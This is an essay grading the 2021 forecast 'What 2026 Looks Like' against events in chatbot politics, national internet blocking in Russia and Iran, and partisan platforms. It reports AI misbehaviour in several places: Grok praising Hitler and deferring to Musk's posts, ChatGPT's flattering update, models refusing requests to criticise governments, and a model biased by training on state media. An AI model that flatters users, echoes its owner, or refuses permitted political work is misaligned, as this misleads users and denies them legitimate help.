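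In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. This was accurate, but it annoyed people on the right, and Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. It added this line to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. With the new prompt, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violence.

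On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok. xAI later apologised and blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* lists the changes to Grok's prompt. On 8 July, xAI removed a line that allowed politically incorrect answers. On 11 July, it told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July it went back to a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

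Kokotajlo predicted the cycle correctly, but not how companies would fix their chatbots. He expected them to change the reward signal and the training data, which takes time. xAI instead mostly edited a few sentences of Grok's instructions, which is quick and gives much less control. The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under successive prompts and found that by 11 July its answers had moved right on more than half of them. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, as FlowingData noted in *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok that ran without these instructions answered much like ChatGPT and Gemini.

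AFP reported that when a user asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up posts by its owner, Elon Musk, before answering. In AFP's own tests, Grok did this only for certain questions.

### The order against "woke AI"

The American government also has a rule about the politics of chatbots, but it is much narrower than China's. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its main example of an ideology to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion. The guidance that followed in December mostly asks suppliers for paperwork, such as usage policies and information about the model, and for a way for users to report bad answers.

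A company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the order, whereas a Chinese company needs approval before opening its chatbot to the public. Still, most developers sell much the same model to everyone, so a rule for government buyers could affect other users too. The order gives companies another reason to advertise their neutrality. Anthropic, for example, has publicised Claude's score of 94% on the company's own test of even-handedness.

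### Do the chatbots disagree?

On most political questions, a chatbot's nationality makes little difference. The best evidence comes from a study of Sweden's September 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write essays, speeches and other texts about 107 policy proposals, and scored how far each text supported the proposal. The Chinese model DeepSeek's pattern of support closely resembled those of Claude, Gemini and the French model Mistral. Its average correlation with the other five models was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Grok had the lowest average, 0.63.

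Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 to +2, it scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged about zero. Bruinsma and colleagues tested Grok through a service for developers. The business version had seemed fairly neutral in 2025, so xAI may since have moved some of the slant from the prompt into the model, though the two tests asked different questions.

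Other tests also set Grok apart, but less clearly. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left. Grok scored slightly to the right, but its answers were so inconsistent that the difference from neutral wasn't statistically significant. The evidence reviewed in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) is mixed, and some evaluations put Grok with the left-leaning majority.

So Collier's developer was largely right about the underlying views. DeepSeek can agree with Claude about Swedish taxes because the Chinese Communist Party has no position on them, but the two models differ on subjects the party cares about.

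Chinese state media can also influence American chatbots. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in data used to train language models. When the researchers trained an American model, Llama 2, on 6,400 more of these articles, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. In 88% of comparisons, Claude Opus described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

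Osmonbekov also reports tests by Meta's Oversight Board, in which ten models, most of them American, refused 34% of requests to criticise governments that restrict speech and 14% of requests to criticise those of freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five for one about Trump. But in *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5, a newer model, complied with 83% of requests involving claims critical of China, compared with 70% for harmless political claims.

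### Less advanced, but by how much?

The prediction that chatbots outside the Western Left would be less advanced holds for China, but the gap is a matter of months. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 was released in June, about six months after GPT-5.2.

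Russia is further behind. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. In the story, Russia and China are separate internet territories.

Grok fits the prediction least well. It has never been underfunded like the story's Christian Coalition, because its owner is the richest man in the world. Grok 4 took first place on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis when xAI released it in July 2025, though by late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

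### Rewards for changing minds

There is no public evidence that any company rewards its chatbot for changing users' political views. Kokotajlo told Collier that someone at OpenAI thought the product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. This claim is hearsay, and the aim it describes is commercial rather than political.

Training a chatbot to please users may even make it less likely to change their minds, because it can please them by agreeing with whatever they believe. In April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and ChatGPT became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

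A slight, secret bias in one company's chatbot would be hard to detect, as Kokotajlo said. But the 2021 story describes biasing chatbots as ordinary industry practice, which thousands of employees would know about, and no whistleblower has come forward.

| Claim in the 2021 story | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Western platforms censor more each year | Wrong | X cut back from 2022 and Meta from 2025 |
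| A newsfeed earns reward for preventing censorable posts | Cannot be judged | No sign of it, but most platforms keep their ranking systems private |
| Western chatbots discuss politics instead of changing the subject | Correct | The models in the Swedish study refused about 1% of requests |
| Companies reward chatbots for giving users "better views" | Wrong | A normal industry practice would have left traces |
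| China pursues AI censorship with more enthusiasm than the West | Correct | Chatbots need approval before launch and must pass tests of what they refuse |
| Chatbots repeat their makers' party line | Partly correct | True of China on sensitive subjects and at times of Grok; other American companies aim for neutrality |
| Offence and screenshots lead companies to adjust their chatbots, again and again | Correct | Gemini and Grok both fit, though xAI mostly changed instructions and not training |
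| Chatbots from different territories hold different views | Partly correct | They differ on their own governments' sensitive subjects and agree on most others |
| Chatbots outside the Western Left are generally less advanced | Correct | China is months behind and Russia further, though Grok briefly led |

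## The division of the internet by country and by party

Two of the story's four internet territories belong to the governments in Beijing and Moscow, and the other two belong to the Western Left and the Western Right. Unlike a government, a political camp can't order telecom companies to cut off a website, so its territory exists only if people choose to stay in it.

### China's old border

The Chinese territory predicted for 2026 was easy to foresee because China already had a separate internet in 2021. Its firewall, which filters traffic at the country's borders, had blocked Facebook and Twitter since 2009 and later blocked most of Google. People used WeChat and Weibo instead.

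American AI companies now also keep Chinese users out. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began cutting off developers there who were building on its models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese owners, wherever they are based. China's registration rules would keep an unapproved foreign chatbot off the market anyway, so both sides now restrict access to AI, whereas Beijing had blocked foreign social media largely on its own.

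### Russia's new one

Russia has changed far more since the story appeared. Before the war in Ukraine, the authorities rarely interfered with foreign apps, according to The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026). Within weeks of the full-scale invasion in 2022, they blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and since 2025 they have targeted messaging apps.

Russia laid the legal and technical groundwork for a divided internet before the story was written, as Mediazona's *Behind the curtain* (2026) explains. In 2018 it tried to block the messenger Telegram by blacklisting the addresses of its servers. Telegram kept moving to new addresses, and the regulator blacklisted millions that belonged to Amazon and other cloud companies before it gave up. A 2019 law then required every internet provider to install filtering boxes that only the regulator controls. The boxes examine traffic to identify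 which kind of app produced it, so changing addresses no longer helps. The regulator can then block the app or slow it down by any amount. But the boxes can't always handle the load, and blocked sites sometimes come back for a while.

Russia's government announced on 12 February 2026 that it had blocked WhatsApp, which had more than 100 million users in the country, according to Dawn's *Russia blocks WhatsApp and Telegram* (2026). It had tightened restrictions on Telegram two days earlier. The state wants people to move to Max, a messenger from the Russian company VK that lacks end-to-end encryption, which stops an app's operator from reading messages. Phones sold in Russia must come with Max, schools and universities had to move their messages to it, and some people could not log in to the state services portal without it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). In July mobile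 carriers agreed to stop charging for the data Max uses, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). Max had 77.5 million monthly users by February. In June it had 86.2 million and overtook Telegram, according to figures from the research company Mediascope that Проскура reported in *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России* (2026).

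The state can also switch off mobile internet across a whole region, though wired connections have often kept working. The FSB, Russia's security service, orders these shutdowns, officially because Ukrainian drones can navigate by mobile networks. Central Moscow lost mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March 2026. Amnezia, which provides a VPN that gets around blocks by routing traffic through a server elsewhere, counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October, as Pedler reported in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026).

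During a shutdown, phones are supposed to reach only the sites on a permitted list. The list began in September 2025 with 57 entries, including banks, online shops, state media and Max. The government can also use it to pressure companies, because those that let VPN users in risk being removed from it. According to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026), the digital ministry told hosting companies in August 2026 to move the permitted sites to separate blocks of addresses. This would make it harder for VPNs and banned sites to hide among them. If phones and home connections could reach only those blocks, Russia would have a fully separate internet. In April, the analysts at Re:Russia thought this was still some way off.

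For now, many Russians still get around the blocks. In March 2026 people downloaded the five most popular VPNs from Google's app store 9.2 million times, 14 times as many as a year earlier. Some Russians, including government officials, keep Max on a second phone because they don't trust it. Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev posts regularly on X, which people in Russia can open only with a VPN.

Nobody seems to know how many Russians have left the foreign apps. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) published figures from the consultancy Digital Budget showing that, on Android phones, WhatsApp lost 30% of its users in the year to September 2026 while Telegram grew by about a quarter, to 114 million. The Telegram total looks high for a country of roughly 145 million people, some of whom have iPhones. In June, Antipov's *WhatsApp минус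 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026) put Telegram's loss at nearly half. Either way, tens of millions of Russians still use Telegram, which their government is trying to shut down.

In "What 2026 Looks Like", people don't notice the edges of their internet territory, but Russians notice theirs whenever they turn off a VPN to buy a train ticket, because the railway's website blocks VPN users.

### Iran and the wider trend

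The story doesn't mention Iran, which went further than Russia in 2026. As Vesteinsson reported in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), the government imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days in January while it crushed mass protests. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, the government cut off most of the population for about 88 days. Before the second shutdown ended, telecom companies began selling "Internet Pro", which gave customers access to the internet outside Iran at five times the normal price if they consented to surveillance.

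Iran had shut down its internet before, including for about a week in November 2019, but never for this long. The shutdown proved hard to keep up. In June, Habibinia (2026) reported in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* that Instagram and TikTok were still very difficult to reach, even with a VPN. But by September, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*, the authorities had restored international access to its earlier level, and the first vice-president was complaining that filtering undermined security by driving so many people to VPNs.

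*Seismic Shifts* is the 2026 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, an annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House. It reports that internet freedom fell for the 16th year in a row, worsening in 16 of the 38 countries covered and improving in 8. Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 other countries this year, so the counts don't describe the whole world. The decline began more than a decade before ChatGPT was released, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

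Democracies are also putting up barriers, mostly age restrictions, which do not appear in the story. By June 2026, ten of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or begun to enforce age checks for social media or other non-pornographic material. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s had led platforms to delete about 5 million accounts by March.

### Left and right

The closest thing in the West to an internet divided by party is the split of Twitter's audience across several platforms. Donald Trump launched Truth Social in 2022, after Twitter and Facebook banned him. Elon Musk bought Twitter later that year, and some left-wing users went to Bluesky. Meta opened Threads, a similar service tied to Instagram, in 2023.

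None of the newcomers is large by the standards of American social media. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, 21% of American adults used X, 8% Threads, 4% Bluesky and 3% Truth Social. Republicans were more likely to use X and Truth Social, and Democrats to use Threads and Bluesky, but 84% of all adults used YouTube and 71% used Facebook. At least 55% of adults therefore used both YouTube and Facebook (84 + 71 − 100), while at most 7% used Bluesky or Truth Social. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that X's American news audience had moved to the right, but that Threads and Bluesky each reached no more than 2% of people for news across the countries it surveyed.

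People who join a new platform often keep the old one. Pew tracked 500 people with large online audiences who post about the news. In the months after the 2024 election, the share with a Bluesky account rose from 21% to 43%, and it was 69% among those on the left. Yet 82% of the whole group still had an account on X. Kokotajlo made roughly this point when he cited the leftists who stayed on X as evidence against his own forecast.

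The best evidence for sorting by platform comes from *Characterizing the Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024), in which Di Martino and colleagues proposed the term "echo platforms" for whole platforms that work like echo chambers. In 117 million posts about the 2020 American election from nine platforms, they found that small right-wing platforms such as Gab and Parler were at the edge of the network, carried less reliable news and had more politically uniform users than Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Twitter.

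The data come from 2020, so the study shows that echo platforms existed before the story but can't show whether they have grown since. It also compares platforms rather than following people between them, so it can't show whether someone who posts on Gab also uses YouTube. A platform full of conservatives may have attracted people who were already conservative rather than changed their views.

Experiments give limited support to the claim that people adopt the opinions of their territory. During the 2020 election, Nyhan and colleagues cut the amount of content that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and the users' political attitudes didn't measurably change. A later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, found that users who switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm moved towards conservative positions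 on some current issues, though not towards the Republican Party. A feed can evidently shift some opinions, but neither result looks like the wholesale conformity in the story.

### The Christian Coalition

The Mormons have not built their own internet, but conservative and religious companies sell many of the services one would need. Reagan.com offers email, and Gab and Truth Social are social networks. Rumble hosts videos and rents out cloud computing, GiveSendGo handles Christian crowdfunding, and PublicSquare, a marketplace for conservative shoppers, has moved into payments. Gab has a chatbot, and Gloo sells AI tools to churches.

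Several of these products, including Reagan.com, Gab, Rumble and GiveSendGo, were running before August 2021. They have different owners and don't form a single service with one set of rules. A customer who signed up for all of them would probably still use an Apple phone or one that runs Google's software. The story was right that such products would find buyers, but no one has come close to offering a full set.

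### Whether costly AI drew the borders

In the story, a small company rents a large company's model, which reflects the large company's politics. Real businesses also rent models from large companies. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received nearly 90% of what businesses spent on access to language models.

It is more doubtful that a company renting an AI model also gets the provider's politics. When Truth Social added an AI search engine in August 2025, it used technology from Perplexity, a mainstream company in San Francisco. Journalists who tried the search engine found that it relied heavily on conservative outlets such as Fox News, so Truth Social did not have to accept a liberal selection of sources. But its answers still rejected Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen. This partly supports the prediction in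 "What 2026 Looks Like", because the rented model produced an answer that Truth Social's owner can't have wanted.

Open-weight models weaken the mechanism further, because companies can retrain them and use them across the story's borders. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and nobody has suggested that the service promotes the Communist Party's views. The Russian search company Yandex also built on Qwen, as the chatbot evidence showed. American and Russian companies would be unlikely to share a Chinese model if each territory needed its own models to enforce its opinions.

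Law, ownership and war explain the actual divisions much better than language models do. Russia passed its filtering law in 2019 and blocked the big American platforms when it invaded Ukraine. Iran cut people off from the internet during an uprising and then a war. Trump needed a new platform because executives had banned him, and many left-wing users wanted one because Twitter had a new owner. The United States used a 2024 law to force the sale of TikTok's American business, which went through in January 2026. All of this could have happened without language models. Kokotajlo came close to this view when Collier listed Gab, Truth Social and Bluesky, saying, "But it didn't need the technological push, I guess."

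So far, AI services have mostly followed divisions of the internet that governments had already made, but AI may yet have a larger effect on them. Machine learning could help filters recognise disguised VPN traffic. If people come to get most of their information from chatbots, rules about which chatbots they can use will matter more than rules about websites.

| Claim in the 2021 story | Grade | Reason |
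|---|---|---|
| The Chinese Communist Party rules one territory | Correct | It already did in 2021, so the forecast earns little credit |
| Putin rules another | Partly correct | Russia has cut itself off much further, but the border leaks, and war and law explain it better than AI |
| The Western Left and Western Right rule separate territories | Wrong | Partisan platforms are small, and most Americans still share the large ones |
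| Many small filter bubbles give way to a few very big ones | Cannot be judged | Only the platforms know which views each user meets |
| Most people mostly stay in one territory and adopt its opinions | Wrong | Chinese users mostly stayed in theirs before 2021; Russians cross by VPN and Americans mix platforms |
| A "Christian Coalition" builds a full set of internet services | Wrong | Separate companies sell some of the parts, several of them since before the story |
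| Costly AI pushes small companies into the censorship of large ones | Partly correct | Most rent from a few providers, but they can set many of their own rules or use open-weight models |
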